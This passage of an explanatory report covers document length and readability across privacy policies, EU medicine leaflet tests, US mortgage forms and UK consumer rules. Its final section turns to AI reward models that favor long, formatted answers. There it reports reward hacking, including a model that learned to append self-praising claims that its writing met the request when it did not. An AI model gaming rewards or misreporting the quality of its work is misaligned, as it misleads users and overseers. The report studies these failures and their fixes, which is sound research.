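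| Wagner | Mean words | 2,159 (March 2011) | 4,191 (March 2021) |

Policies were already getting longer before 2018, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of the law. In Wagner's data, policies that came to mention the GDPR grew by 928 words on average between March and June 2018, while the others grew by 159. A similar gap appeared when California's privacy law took effect in 2020. Policies that came to mention that law grew by 1,104 words, while the others shrank by 164, a change too small to be statistically significant. Companies that mention a law may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having more lawyers, but they are unlikely to have lengthened their policies for unrelated reasons both times.

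### Longer, and not much clearer

The added text gave people some new information. Linden and colleagues used software to classify each policy's content and found that many more policies in the EU sample now explained how long the company keeps data and how users can see or delete it. Informing users about these things was one of the law's main aims.

The writing itself hardly changed. In the EU sample, the share of sentences in the passive voice went from 10.75 to 10.90 percent, and average sentence length fell by about 5 percent. While 25 percent of companies became more specific about what they do with data, 23 percent became less specific. Linden and colleagues also asked 470 people to rate screenshots of policies without reading the text. The share who found the EU policies clean and simple rose from 59 to 63 percent, but these ratings concern only layout.

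Readability scores had been getting worse slowly for years. Amos and colleagues put the median privacy policy at grade 11.9 in 2000 and 13.2 in 2019. In Wagner's data, the median reading ease was 31.8 in 2021, and only 6.7 percent of policies scored above the 45 that Florida requires of insurance policies. Wagner also found that programs count words and sentences differently, which can change the scores significantly. The policies in her sample average about 27 words per sentence, while those in the EU sample average about 50. This gap is probably due in part to how software handles lists.

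Vague wording also became more common, despite the regulators' advice. In Amos and colleagues' data, "may include" and "may collect" were among the phrases that spread to the most policies. Wagner used a published list to count words that obscure a statement, such as "mainly" and "significant." The median policy contained 227 of them in March 2018 and 304 in June 2020. Most of that increase came from policies getting longer, but the share of sentences with at least one such word had reached 72 percent by 2021.

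The newest figures come from Tao and colleagues, who collected 74 versions of the privacy policies of nine AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, up to August 2025. They left out Google's and Meta's main policies, which cover much more than AI. The policies averaged 3,346 words, and xAI's averaged 5,646. The median reading grade level rose from 14.8 in 2023 to 15.7 in 2025. About 75 percent of sentences contained a vague word, down from 81 percent in 2023.

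Tao and colleagues point out that these policies are about 54 percent longer than the average website's policy in 2019. However, policies from the mostly popular sites in Wagner's study already averaged 4,191 words in 2021, so AI developers seem to write policies much like those of other large internet companies. The rising grade level is also weak evidence that any individual company's policy became harder to read, because the set of developers with a policy changed from year to year.

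### Completeness against concision

Before the GDPR took effect, the Article 29 Working Party described in its guidelines an "inherent tension" between giving people comprehensive information and being concise. But the guidelines also treat everything listed in Articles 13 and 14 as equally important, and organizations have to provide all of it.

A lawyer who cuts a retailer's privacy policy from 4,000 words to 1,000 might leave out how long the company keeps customers' addresses. A regulator could find that omission in minutes by comparing the policy with the list in Article 13 of the GDPR. Excessive length is harder to prove because the GDPR sets no maximum. The regulator would have to argue that the same information fits into fewer words, and the company could reply that its business is complicated. The careful choice is to leave everything in, even if the lawyer thinks hardly anyone will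 read it.

This explanation is an inference from how the duties are written, and testing it would require counting what regulators punish. The Google and TikTok decisions show that regulators sometimes punish poor presentation, but neither company was fined for the length of its notice. Google was fined for scattering information and describing it vaguely, and TikTok for using the wrong language.

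Vague wording protects companies in a similar way. A new product can make a precise statement false, while "we may use your data to improve our services" will probably still be true. Tao and colleagues suggest that fast product changes and uncertain regulation lead AI developers to use flexible language. For example, Mistral's policy once referred to "best practices" for filtering personal information out of its training data, but a later version refers only to "good practices." Here officials can use the regulators' checklist to object, since "may" is easy to find, but a company can still defend the word by saying it does not yet know what it will do.

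Regulators recommend layered notices as a remedy for length. A short first layer covers the company's identity, its purposes for using data, people's rights, and any uses that would affect them most or surprise them. Links lead to the details, and the complete text should also be available in one place. This is sensible because a reader can stop after the first layer and still know the main points, provided they are chosen well. But a company has little reason to put its most unwelcome practices on the first screen.

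Layered notices can also make information hard to find. Tao and colleagues counted 24 Anthropic help articles on privacy in addition to the company's policy. Extra pages are useful if the main notice already contains what most people need. Otherwise, users have to search many documents, which was one of the French regulator's objections to Google.

### Whether simpler notices help anyone

Even a short, clear notice may make no difference to the people who see it. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested the usual simplification advice on respondents. Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such disclosures are useless, and the two worried that readers would distrust the results if they came out as expected. So they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data.

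The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes the experiment. Respondents took an online survey about risky sexual behavior, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Each person first saw one of six versions of a privacy notice, or a blank screen. All six stated the same policy but differed in how closely they followed the advice to use clear titles, concrete examples, active language, good organization and readable type. The policy was alarming because it let the researchers sell the answers and give them to insurance companies.

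The clearer versions did not improve people's understanding of their rights or make them less willing to answer. Respondents, including those who saw a blank screen, were satisfied with the policy.

The simplest explanation is that most people clicked past the notice, as they do on websites. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewriting a notice won't get people to read it, but much weaker evidence that clear writing doesn't help people who do read. In the Charrows' study, jurors who had been asked to listen to instructions and explain them understood more of the rewritten versions. A technical report by the Behavioural Insights Team, commissioned by the British government, cites earlier research in which better presentation improved people's understanding of contract terms. It also gives estimates of how many people open terms or privacy policies, ranging from under 1 percent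 to about 20 percent.

Close reading doesn't always help either. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 American internet users excerpts from privacy policies about Facebook's facial recognition and Google's automated analysis of emails. Some people saw older, vague wording and others saw newer, explicit wording. Evidence suggested that they had read the excerpts closely, but both groups were equally likely to think they had agreed to the practices, including ones they found highly intrusive. Strahilevitz thinks lawyers focus on the wording, while other people rely on what they already believe companies are allowed to do.

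In testimony to Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) went further and said that simplified disclosures would have no effect on consumers or on the companies that collect their data. The experiment supports the claim about consumers, at least for notices that people see while trying to do something else, but it did not study companies.

Companies may well respond to disclosure duties even if their customers don't read the results, because other people do. Amos and colleagues built their collection partly so that researchers could make policies more useful to regulators and journalists. They also explain that in the United States, companies disclosed their practices mostly voluntarily, and the Federal Trade Commission checked whether the disclosures were accurate. An official can hold a company to its published policy even if no customer has read it.

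Detailed privacy policies also let outsiders check for omissions, which they couldn't do if companies published only a friendly paragraph about valuing privacy. Amos and colleagues compared policies with earlier measurements of what websites do. Nearly 95 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites used web beacons (tiny hidden images that track visitors), but in 2019 only 26 percent of policies mentioned them. The two figures come from different samples of sites, and some companies may explain beacons in a linked policy, but the gap is very large.

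This is a good argument for complete disclosure, but it doesn't justify giving everyone the same text. An investigator needs all the details and will read 4,000 words to get them. A person signing up for an app needs to know the one or two practices that would change her mind. Vague wording fails both readers. If a policy says only what a company "may" do, for example, the investigator can't prove that the company broke a promise.

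Anthropic and OpenAI now have AI tools that answer questions about their privacy documents, according to Tao and colleagues. These tools could save users from searching through a long policy and its supplements. But if the policy states only that the company "may" use their conversations for research, an accurate answer can't be more definite than that.

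## Pass marks based on tests with readers, 1998 to 2026

Some regulators ask for evidence from real readers instead of leaving a judge to imagine the average consumer. Reader tests can reveal faults that a formula misses. For example, the insurer's letter that replaced "because" with a period would do badly on a test that asked customers why the company had cancelled their policy.

### The test for medicine leaflets

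The European Commission had a guideline on readable medicine leaflets in 1998, but evidence from patients became compulsory only for medicines authorized after October 30, 2005. The European Commission's *Guidance concerning consultations with target patient groups for the package leaflet* (2006) explains that the leaflet must reflect the results of consulting patients, and that the company has to give those results to the regulator. EU law leaves the method open. The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one that companies can use:

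1. The company decides which information matters most, such as how to take the medicine and its significant side effects. It writes 12 to 15 questions about this information and sets down the correct answers in advance.
2. It recruits people who can imagine needing the medicine. It leaves out doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and tries to include people who don't use written documents at work or who find them difficult.
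3. An interviewer tries out the questions on three to six people.
4. The interviewer then meets ten new people one at a time, for up to 45 minutes each, and gives them a full-color copy of the leaflet. She asks the questions aloud, in random order and in different words from the leaflet's. Participants look for the information, explain it in their own words and say what they would do.
5. If the results are poor, the company revises the leaflet and tests it on people who haven't taken part before. It repeats this until a group of ten gives satisfactory answers.
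6. It tests the same version on ten more people. The leaflet passes if at least 16 of the 20 answered each question correctly.

The pass mark is 81 percent, or about 16 participants in 20, because 90 percent should find the information and 90 percent of those who find it should understand it. The company can't average its results across questions, so good answers about storing the medicine don't make up for bad answers about an overdose.

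People can find an instruction without knowing how to follow it. Effortmark's *Usability as a legal requirement* describes a test of a leaflet for a medical cream that patients had to keep below 25 degrees Celsius. Participants found the temperature easily but did not know whether to store the cream in the fridge or an ordinary cupboard.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee approval. The company also submits its questions, the answers, the interviewer's notes and the versions it tested, and an assessor decides whether the evidence is good enough.

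### How much a pass proves

The pass mark applies to each question rather than to each participant. If exactly 16 of 20 participants answer each of 15 questions correctly, there are 60 wrong answers. If these are spread evenly, each participant gets three questions wrong, so a leaflet can pass even if every participant misunderstood something important.

Twenty people is also a small sample. The table gives the chance that at least 16 of them answer a question correctly, depending on what share of all patients could do so. It assumes the company picked the participants at random, which companies don't have to do.

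| Share of all patients who could answer | Chance of at least 16 correct answers in 20 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

If only 70 percent of patients can answer the question about overdoses, a leaflet tested on 20 people still has a 24 percent chance of passing on that question. Testing it on three separate groups of 20 would raise the chance of at least one pass to 56 percent. A good leaflet can also fail by chance. If 90 percent of patients could answer each of 15 questions, and results on different questions were independent, the leaflet would fall below the pass mark on at least one question about half the time.

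To address the problem of small samples, the Commission requires the same version to succeed with a second group of ten readers, and it treats the test mainly as a way to find faults to correct.

The company also chooses the questions, and easy ones would let a bad leaflet pass. The European Commission prohibits trivial questions written to ensure success, and advises companies not to avoid serious safety issues. In *User test*, Kim Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines agency, tells colleagues to watch for questions that participants can answer with "yes" or "no" or by saying they would talk to their doctor. Talking to a doctor is sensible for almost any problem with a medicine, so that answer hardly shows whether someone understood the warning.

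Even good questions have a weakness, because the leaflet's writer knows them in advance. The Commission recommends that the writer help draft them, so that she learns from the test. After a failed round, she could put the 15 tested facts in bold and leave the rest of the leaflet as confusing as before. The next round has new participants but can reuse the same questions. This does little harm if the questions cover everything important. A company could check by asking the last ten people some new questions.

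### Whether leaflets that passed are good

*Study on the Package Leaflets and the Summaries of Product Characteristics* (van Dijk, Monteiro and colleagues, 2014), written for the Commission, combined a review of research with a Europe-wide survey of interested groups and an online discussion. It reports that leaflets produced since testing became compulsory seem clearer and easier to use, but that their language was still often too complex, especially on dosage, side effects and interactions with other medicines. The most common complaints about layout were small type, narrow line spacing and excessive length.

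Much of this evidence is opinion, so it can't show how much testing improved the leaflets. GaBI Online's *Biosimilar drug packaging does not meet EU guidelines on readability* describes a study of leaflets for 35 biosimilars (medicines closely modeled on existing biological drugs) that the EU had authorized by August 2017. The researchers assessed the leaflets using the EU guidelines and the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, a formula whose results are weak evidence of what patients understood.

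Patients sometimes get a different text from the one that passed. A company normally has to test only one language version, and van Dijk and colleagues found that translators sometimes turn the tested everyday wording back into formal language. Regulators can also demand last-minute changes, which the company then doesn't test.

Other faults are in the template that all companies have to follow. Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor (2015), in *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates*, found that readers could locate information more easily with a redesigned template. The wording of headings had different effects in different languages, so they recommended testing each translation. A company that finds a confusing heading in its own test may have no power to replace it.

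The Commission accepted that the leaflets needed improvement, according to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in health regulation. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2017) then planned to review the readability guideline and make sure translations kept the everyday language introduced through testing.

### Two experiments on mortgage forms

A pass mark can't show whether a new document is better than the one it replaces. A form that only 60 percent of borrowers understand may still be a great improvement, and one that 95 percent understand may be no better than the old form. Two American agencies dealt with this by giving some people the existing mortgage forms and others a new design.

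The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces laws against deceptive business practices, went first. For *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) began by interviewing 36 people in one Maryland county who had recently taken out a mortgage, and had them bring their loan documents. Many had more expensive loans than they believed, or penalties for early repayment they didn't know about. Some seemed to learn of these terms during the interview.

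In late 2005 they tested 819 recent borrowers in 12 places around the country. Half got the existing forms for two invented loans, and half got a three-page prototype. People with the existing forms answered 61 percent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 80 percent for the prototype. These are some of the items they got wrong:

| What borrowers had to identify | Wrong with existing forms | Wrong with prototype |
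|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| Penalty for refinancing within two years | 68% | 44% |
| Loan amount | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| A large final "balloon" payment | 30% | 30% |

Of these items, only the loan amount would have met the EU's pass mark for leaflets. Nearly all of them improved, some enormously, but a list of failures would not have shown that.

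Part of the gain came from changing the content. For example, the prototype stated the total up-front charges, which the law didn't require on the old forms. Lacko and Pappalardo could also drop legally required items that they thought confusing or less important, which an ordinary lender couldn't do. Prime borrowers, who generally have better credit, and subprime borrowers benefited similarly. With the old forms, the two groups answered 62.0 and 59.6 percent of the questions correctly, so weak credit was not the main reason people misunderstood.

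In 2010 Congress told the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to combine two overlapping sets of mortgage disclosures. The bureau's contractor, Kleimann Communication Group, developed new forms through ten rounds of interviews and then compared them with the old ones in an experiment, reported in *Know Before You Owe* (2013). The 858 participants, in 20 places, included experienced borrowers and people who only planned to buy or refinance a home. Each spent about an hour with either the old forms or the new ones. Those with the old forms answered 59.3 percent of 39 questions correctly, and those with the new forms answered 76.2 percent correctly.

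The new forms did significantly worse on only one question, which asked for the estimated closing costs. With the new form, 46.3 percent of people gave the right figure, compared with 86.2 percent for the equivalent question about the old form. Almost everyone else who used the new form gave the "cash to close," the amount the buyer has to bring to the closing, because the form displayed it more prominently.

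The new form had a real fault, but the comparison also somewhat favored the old one. The old form's version of the question asked about "settlement charges," and those words appeared in a large heading on its first page. In its guideline for leaflets, the Commission warns against questions that people can answer by matching words in this way.

The CFPB redesigned that part of the form to give closing costs their own row, and the contractor tested the change with 12 more people. Twelve people are enough to reveal a mistake that half of all readers make, but too few to show that the revised form was as good as the old one on this question.

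Kleimann Communication Group tested forms it had helped to design, so it had an interest in a good result. This matters less because it published the results for every question, including the bad result. The questions also covered topics that researchers and consumer advocates considered important, so no lender with something to hide helped choose them.

### Making firms responsible for understanding

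Neither experiment included a lender trying to sell a loan. Lauren Willis, a law professor, thought this made the results a poor guide to the market. In the abstract that appears in Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on the CFPB and Consumer Comprehension*, she predicts that firms "will run circles around" disclosures once the studies end and marketing begins. For instance, a broker can tell a borrower that the form is a formality and hurry her into signing.

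Willis proposed requiring firms to show that their customers understand what they buy. A firm would then have a reason to explain a product properly, and to simplify it if explaining didn't work. Better wording has limits. Even with the FTC's prototype, 59 percent of borrowers couldn't say why a loan's interest rate may differ from its annual percentage rate, which also reflects certain fees. The Federal Reserve concluded from its own tests of financial disclosures that some content is hard to convey even in plain language.

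The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a milder version of such a rule in its Consumer Duty, which took effect on July 31, 2023. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty* requires firms, "where appropriate," to test communications before sending them to customers and to regularly monitor their effect afterwards. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that whether testing is appropriate depends on factors such as the communication's purpose and its recipients' characteristics. Firms should change a text if the tests show that people misunderstand it.

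The FCA also has a rule of thumb that firms should test for the purposes of the Duty about as much as they test to increase sales, and the law firm Pinsent Masons recommends taking it seriously. A bank that tests five versions of a credit card advertisement can't easily claim that testing its explanation of the charges would cost too much.

The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026) reports how this has worked in practice, drawing partly on a September 2025 survey of 38 firms. Some firms said they had tested their communications but had little evidence of it, and the testing was often superficial, done only once or poorly documented. Others tested on very small, unrepresentative groups, or changed a text without checking whether the change worked. The FCA doesn't say how many firms had each problem, so we can't tell from the review how common good testing is.

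Several firms treated sales figures or an absence of complaints as evidence that customers understood. New Zealand's welfare ministry offered similarly weak evidence when it reported that it had received no feedback. Sherwood lists the same mistake among the lessons of leaflet testing: "Haven't complained is not the same as being satisfied." Sales figures are even less informative, because a misleading advertisement can sell a product well.

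The best example in the review is a firm that tests all new product communications on customers in vulnerable circumstances, such as people with little confidence using digital services. It redrafts each text until they correctly recall at least 80 percent of the key points. That target looks similar to the EU's, but the firm set it itself, and the FCA doesn't require others to adopt it. Recalling a point is also easier than using it. A customer may remember that her insurance has a £500 excess without realizing that she has to pay the first £500 of a claim herself.

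The Duty may change, since the FCA consulted in 2026 on revisions to its rules and guidance.

### An international definition

In June 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a plain-language standard, ISO 24495-1. ISO's *Plain language* (2023) defines plain language by whether the intended readers can easily find, understand and use what they need, as does the Plain Language Association International. It says plain language is about how well readers can use a document, rather than "mechanical measures such as readability formulas."

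The standard has four principles: a document should be relevant, findable, understandable and usable. Its advice on headings, familiar words and concise sentences comes under "findable" and "understandable". Readers will probably be able to use a document that follows this advice, but according to ISO, the only way to be sure is to keep evaluating it.

Relevance is a useful addition to what the leaflet test covers. A company writes its questions about information already in the leaflet, so the test can't detect missing information. Van Dijk and colleagues found that leaflets often contain too little information about a medicine's benefits to let patients make a balanced decision. Under ISO's approach, the writer works out what readers need to know before selecting the content. If two audiences need different things, the main one has priority, so a tax form should suit taxpayers before it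 suits the tax agency.

ISO words its guidelines as what authors "should" do and includes a sample checklist in an annex. An organization could complete the checklist without speaking to a reader, which would reduce the standard to another list of writing rules. The International Plain Language Federation's *Where ISO 24495-1 is available* reports that the standard exists in more than 10 languages and that some countries have adopted it as a national standard. Neither fact shows how many organizations carry out the evaluation.

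### What testing costs

The CFPB began its interviews in January 2011 and finished its experiment in August 2013, according to an account from STC, a professional society for technical communicators. The project also included seven more rounds of interviews in English and Spanish. That much testing was reasonable for forms that lenders across the country would have to use, but nobody could do it for every letter a bank sends.

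The leaflet test is much cheaper. Its last 20 interviews take at most 15 hours, although recruitment, failed rounds and analysis add to that. The Commission also lets companies save money by testing only one language and, where appropriate, by relying on earlier tests of similar leaflets. A company might refer to one leaflet with the same text and another with the same layout. Sherwood is skeptical of combining three or more leaflets, because the borrowed parts still have to fit together, and suggests a new test is sometimes easier.

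The FCA allows smaller firms to do less testing. One of its examples is a firm that tests its arrears letters and renewal webpage every two weeks with three to five customers, mostly by phone. If a sentence confuses 30 percent of readers, five calls have an 83 percent chance of reaching at least one of them. If it confuses 10 percent, the chance falls to 41 percent. A few calls are therefore a good way to find faults that confuse many readers, but finding none is poor evidence that none remain. Because the customers change from one test to the next, even less common faults have a fair chance of turning up within a few months.

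### Tests on people who have to pay attention

All these formal tests require people to read something they might otherwise ignore, as most people probably ignored the privacy notices in Ben-Shahar and Chilton's experiment. In a leaflet test, an interviewer waits while the participant looks for the answer. At home, she may give up on a long leaflet in small type and miss an important warning, which van Dijk and colleagues name as one consequence of poor design.

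Reader tests do little to enforce concision. Someone with 45 minutes to answer 15 questions can cope with a few unnecessary paragraphs, so the company loses little by keeping them. It might lose more by cutting them if the assessor thinks one of them contained a necessary warning.

Kleimann Communication Group acknowledged that its participants worked in a supervised room without distractions, and left open whether the results would hold elsewhere. A tester could make the conditions more realistic by limiting the time or mixing the document in with other papers. The final draft of ISO's standard told authors to consider how much time readers will have, how long they will stay focused and how they will be feeling.

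The FCA's main remedy is to monitor customers after the firm sends the document. One firm used website data to find where customers got stuck while buying a product, and tested improvements. Customers needed fewer clicks, and fewer of them called the helpline. These data show how people normally behave, but they are harder to interpret than answers to questions. Fewer calls could mean customers understood more, or that the new page made the phone number harder to find.

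### Understanding that changes no decision

A borrower may understand a form and still sign for the more expensive loan. Some of the borrowers Lacko and Pappalardo interviewed had relied on their loan officer or a friend's recommendation instead of checking the terms. The prototype form raised the share of participants who could identify the cheaper of two loans from 63 to 76 percent, but the experiment couldn't show whether they would have chosen it.

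The CFPB's participants chose between two loans and explained why. The analysis counted their reasons, which averaged 3.09 with the new forms and 2.68 with the old. Giving more reasons is a sign that people had more information to work with, but it doesn't show that they chose the better loan.

Better understanding could make some decisions worse. Van Dijk and colleagues report that long lists of side effects can worry patients, and that problems with leaflets may lead people not to take their medicine as prescribed. A patient who can repeat every side effect helps the leaflet pass its test, but she may stop taking a medicine she needs if the leaflet tells her little about the benefits. The study found no agreement on how best to present benefits and side effects together.

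Regulators have only partly dealt with this. The Commission requires evidence that participants can describe what they would do, which is closer to behavior than recalling a fact. The FCA goes further by telling firms to monitor whether their communications support good outcomes. A lender could send its old arrears letter to a random half of the customers who miss a payment and a new letter to the rest, then compare how many in each group agree on a repayment plan. But the more frightening letter might produce more agreements, so the lender would still have to ask some customers what they thought the letter meant.

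## Reward models that prefer long and formatted answers, 2020 to 2026

AI developers also collect evidence from readers, far more than any regulator does. But they usually ask which of two answers a reader prefers, not whether the reader understood either one. Readers can prefer an answer they have misread or only skimmed.

### From choices to scores

The rater choosing between two answers may be a person or a language model. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that, among public datasets of these choices, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture rely on models of roughly GPT-4's ability, while HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 rely on people.

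To turn these choices into scores, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. If answers A and B have scores a and b, then:

Chance that a rater chooses A = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

The predicted share of raters who choose A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when A's score is higher by 1, and 88 percent when it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

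A language model trained only to raise its score could start writing nonsense, so the developer also penalizes it for drifting away from the way it wrote before. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard target:

Average reward − β × drift from the original model

The developer chooses β. A small β lets the model change a lot.

### How a weak preference becomes a strong one

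Suppose every request has only two possible answers, one long and one short, which are equally good. The model writes each half the time, and raters choose the long one in 55.7 percent of pairs.

1. The odds of a rater choosing the long answer are 55.7 ÷ 44.3 = 1.257.
2. The reward model fits this with a score gap of ln 1.257 = 0.229 in favor of the long answer.
3. Full training multiplies the model's original odds of writing the long answer by e^(0.229 ÷ β). If β is 0.1, that is e^2.29, or about 9.9.
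4. The original odds were even, so the trained model writes the long answer 9.9 times for every short one, or 91 percent of the time.

| β | Share of long answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55.7% |
| 0.5 | 61.3% |
| 0.2 | 75.9% |
| 0.1 | 90.8% |
| 0.05 | 99.0% |

The reward model learned the raters' slight preference exactly, and the second stage of training turned that preference into a habit. The third step assumes that training reaches its theoretical end point, as does the analysis in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). Real training usually stops earlier, but a real model isn't limited to two lengths, so its answers can keep getting longer.

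### Early evidence

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write summaries that people preferred, and part of the improvement disappeared once they controlled for length. For several years researchers mostly treated the extra length as a side effect of the training algorithm.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced the growth in answer length to the reward models. One of its datasets, WebGPT, contains people's choices between long answers to factual questions. People chose the longer answer in 55.7 percent of pairs, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. After training with this reward model, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Among answers of similar length, 2 percent of the gain in reward remained.

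The reward model had already exaggerated the raters' preference for longer answers before anyone trained a language model with it. Most of the pairs were too hard for it to learn, and its scores barely separated the two answers. In most of the pairs it learned easily, raters had chosen the longer answer. It then favored longer answers in other pairs too, including pairs where raters had chosen the shorter one. On test pairs it agreed with the raters 61.5 percent of the time, not much better than a rule of always choosing the longer answer.

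Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language-model judges, which may also have been biased toward length, preferred the resulting answers over the original model's in 56 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent after training with the real reward model. But when the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original model, it won only 48 percent of the time, even though these answers were longer than those produced by training for length. That training must have changed something besides length, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive.

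The models in that study are obsolete, but newer models' answers still grow longer during training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Answers also grew under rubric-based rewards in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), from roughly 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just under the limit.

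### Bold type and bullet points

Reward models also favor features other than length, though length is the best studied. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favored answers with lists, links, bold text and emojis. Biased examples making up less than 1 percent of the training data were enough to give a reward model a strong preference for a format. A language model can quickly learn to exploit such a preference, because adding bold headings is much easier than improving the content.

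Length and formatting are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold type. Plain-language guidance also includes lists and headings, but the SEC's rule recommends bullet lists for complex material. A reward model that favors lists in general will give extra credit for three bullet points even when the question needed one sentence.

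### Newer reward models can punish length

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now select their training data to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works, using grade-school math problems. For each problem, they had a language model write an incorrect solution (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words), then rewrite the correct one at greater length (477 words). A good reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the short or the long version.

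The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model did so, before and after a correction for length.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
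| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, has the classic bias toward longer answers. It can't distinguish a right solution from a wrong one of similar length, and its 83.7 percent score comes from that bias, which happened to favor the right answer in this test. The other four are biased toward shorter answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, is right about 81 percent of the time when the correct solution is short, but only slightly more often than chance when it is long.

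Marking down a 477-word solution to a child's math problem may be reasonable, but a wrong solution still shouldn't score higher. Part of the drop could be justified if the rewriting introduced mistakes into the longer explanations.

To make the correction, Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's internal activations for verbose solutions and for concise ones, and treated the difference between the averages as the direction that represents verbosity. They then removed the part of the activations along that direction before the model computed its score. This closed most of the gap in three of the four newer models but little of it in Skywork-Llama-8B. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. DeBERTa lost its advantage on verbose solutions and had no mathematical ability to make up for the loss.

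### Answers that praise themselves

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same base model for creative writing in two ways, mainly on Chinese material. One used an ordinary reward model that gave each text a single score. The other used a judge model that compared two texts, wrote a critique of them and then scored both.

The model trained on single scores learned to follow its stories and essays with long explanations of how well they met the user's request, even when they didn't.

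| Training signal | Mean answer length | Mean length of self-justification | Public writing benchmark | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 1,872 | 417 | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise comparison | 1,292 | 58 | 8.29 | 3.84 |

More than a fifth of the average answer in the first row is self-justification. Some of that model's answers also degenerated into gibberish during training, but the model still scored higher on the public benchmark. The in-house test exposed the problem, although its scores come from another reward model that Jia and colleagues trained themselves.

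The single-score reward model had matched human choices 64.7 percent of the time on one set of creative writing, compared with 57.5 percent for the pairwise judge. It had also been trained on much more data. A reward model can therefore predict people's choices better and still be worse to train against, because training produces answers unlike any the raters saw.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pairwise comparison, since the training algorithm differed too. When Jia and colleagues applied both methods to a stronger starting model and asked people to compare the results, the pairwise version won 28 times, lost 18 and tied 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

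This training did automatically what a drafter does by hand when she splits sentences to raise a Flesch score. The drafter can see the whole formula and knows when she is exploiting it, but nobody can list everything a reward model rewards. Training also produces far more variations than any drafter could, so it can exploit weaknesses nobody knew about.

### When a longer answer is better

Some of the preference for longer answers is justified. Someone who asks how to appeal a parking fine needs to know the deadline and what evidence to send, so an answer that includes both is longer and better. Lamparth and colleagues cite research showing that part of the link between reward and length reflects real information. They also describe a study in which two fixes weakened the link but more than doubled the failure rate on requests for which raters wanted the longer answer.

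*Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on legal questions, found a correlation of about 0.7 between a model's average answer length and its accuracy. This seems to be mostly because more capable models tend to write more. GPT-5.5 came second in accuracy with some of the shortest answers, at about 990 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words per answer, while the experts' reference answers averaged 536. Much of the extra text was headings, background and undisputed legal points.

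Preference data rarely shows why a rater chose a longer answer. If she preferred the longer of two answers about a parking fine, the dataset records her choice but not whether she valued the deadline it included or just the impression of thoroughness. The Bradley-Terry formula treats both cases the same way.

### Length penalties

The simplest repair subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

Corrected reward = reward − λ × (tokens ÷ 100)

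The developer chooses the length penalty, λ, and applies the same rate to a greeting and a question about tax law. If λ is too low, answers keep growing, and if it is too high, the model leaves out things the user needed.

Singhal and colleagues tried a similar penalty on three datasets. On two, the reward stopped improving. On the third, answers became shorter, but judges preferred the answers from ordinary training. A penalty can also damage a model's reasoning. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), penalizing reasoning that ran past about 8,000 tokens cut accuracy on one benchmark from 24.6 to 20.9 percent.

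*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* offers a better design, which rescales the rewards within each group of answers instead of subtracting a fixed amount per token. Qwen3-8B's answers grew at first during training, then shrank once quality had stabilized, ending at 1,178 tokens, almost exactly their original length. Its score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This is good evidence that training from preferences does not have to make answers longer.

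A penalty may also need replacing as the model changes, far more often than lawmakers could revise a readability statute. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties during training whenever a new fault appears. For creative writing, it introduced a penalty for excessive length at step 25, another for length combined with repeated plot at step 30, and the first one again at step 45. For counseling, it penalized unwanted lectures on psychology and then excessive restating of the client's words.

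### Balancing the data and estimating the bias

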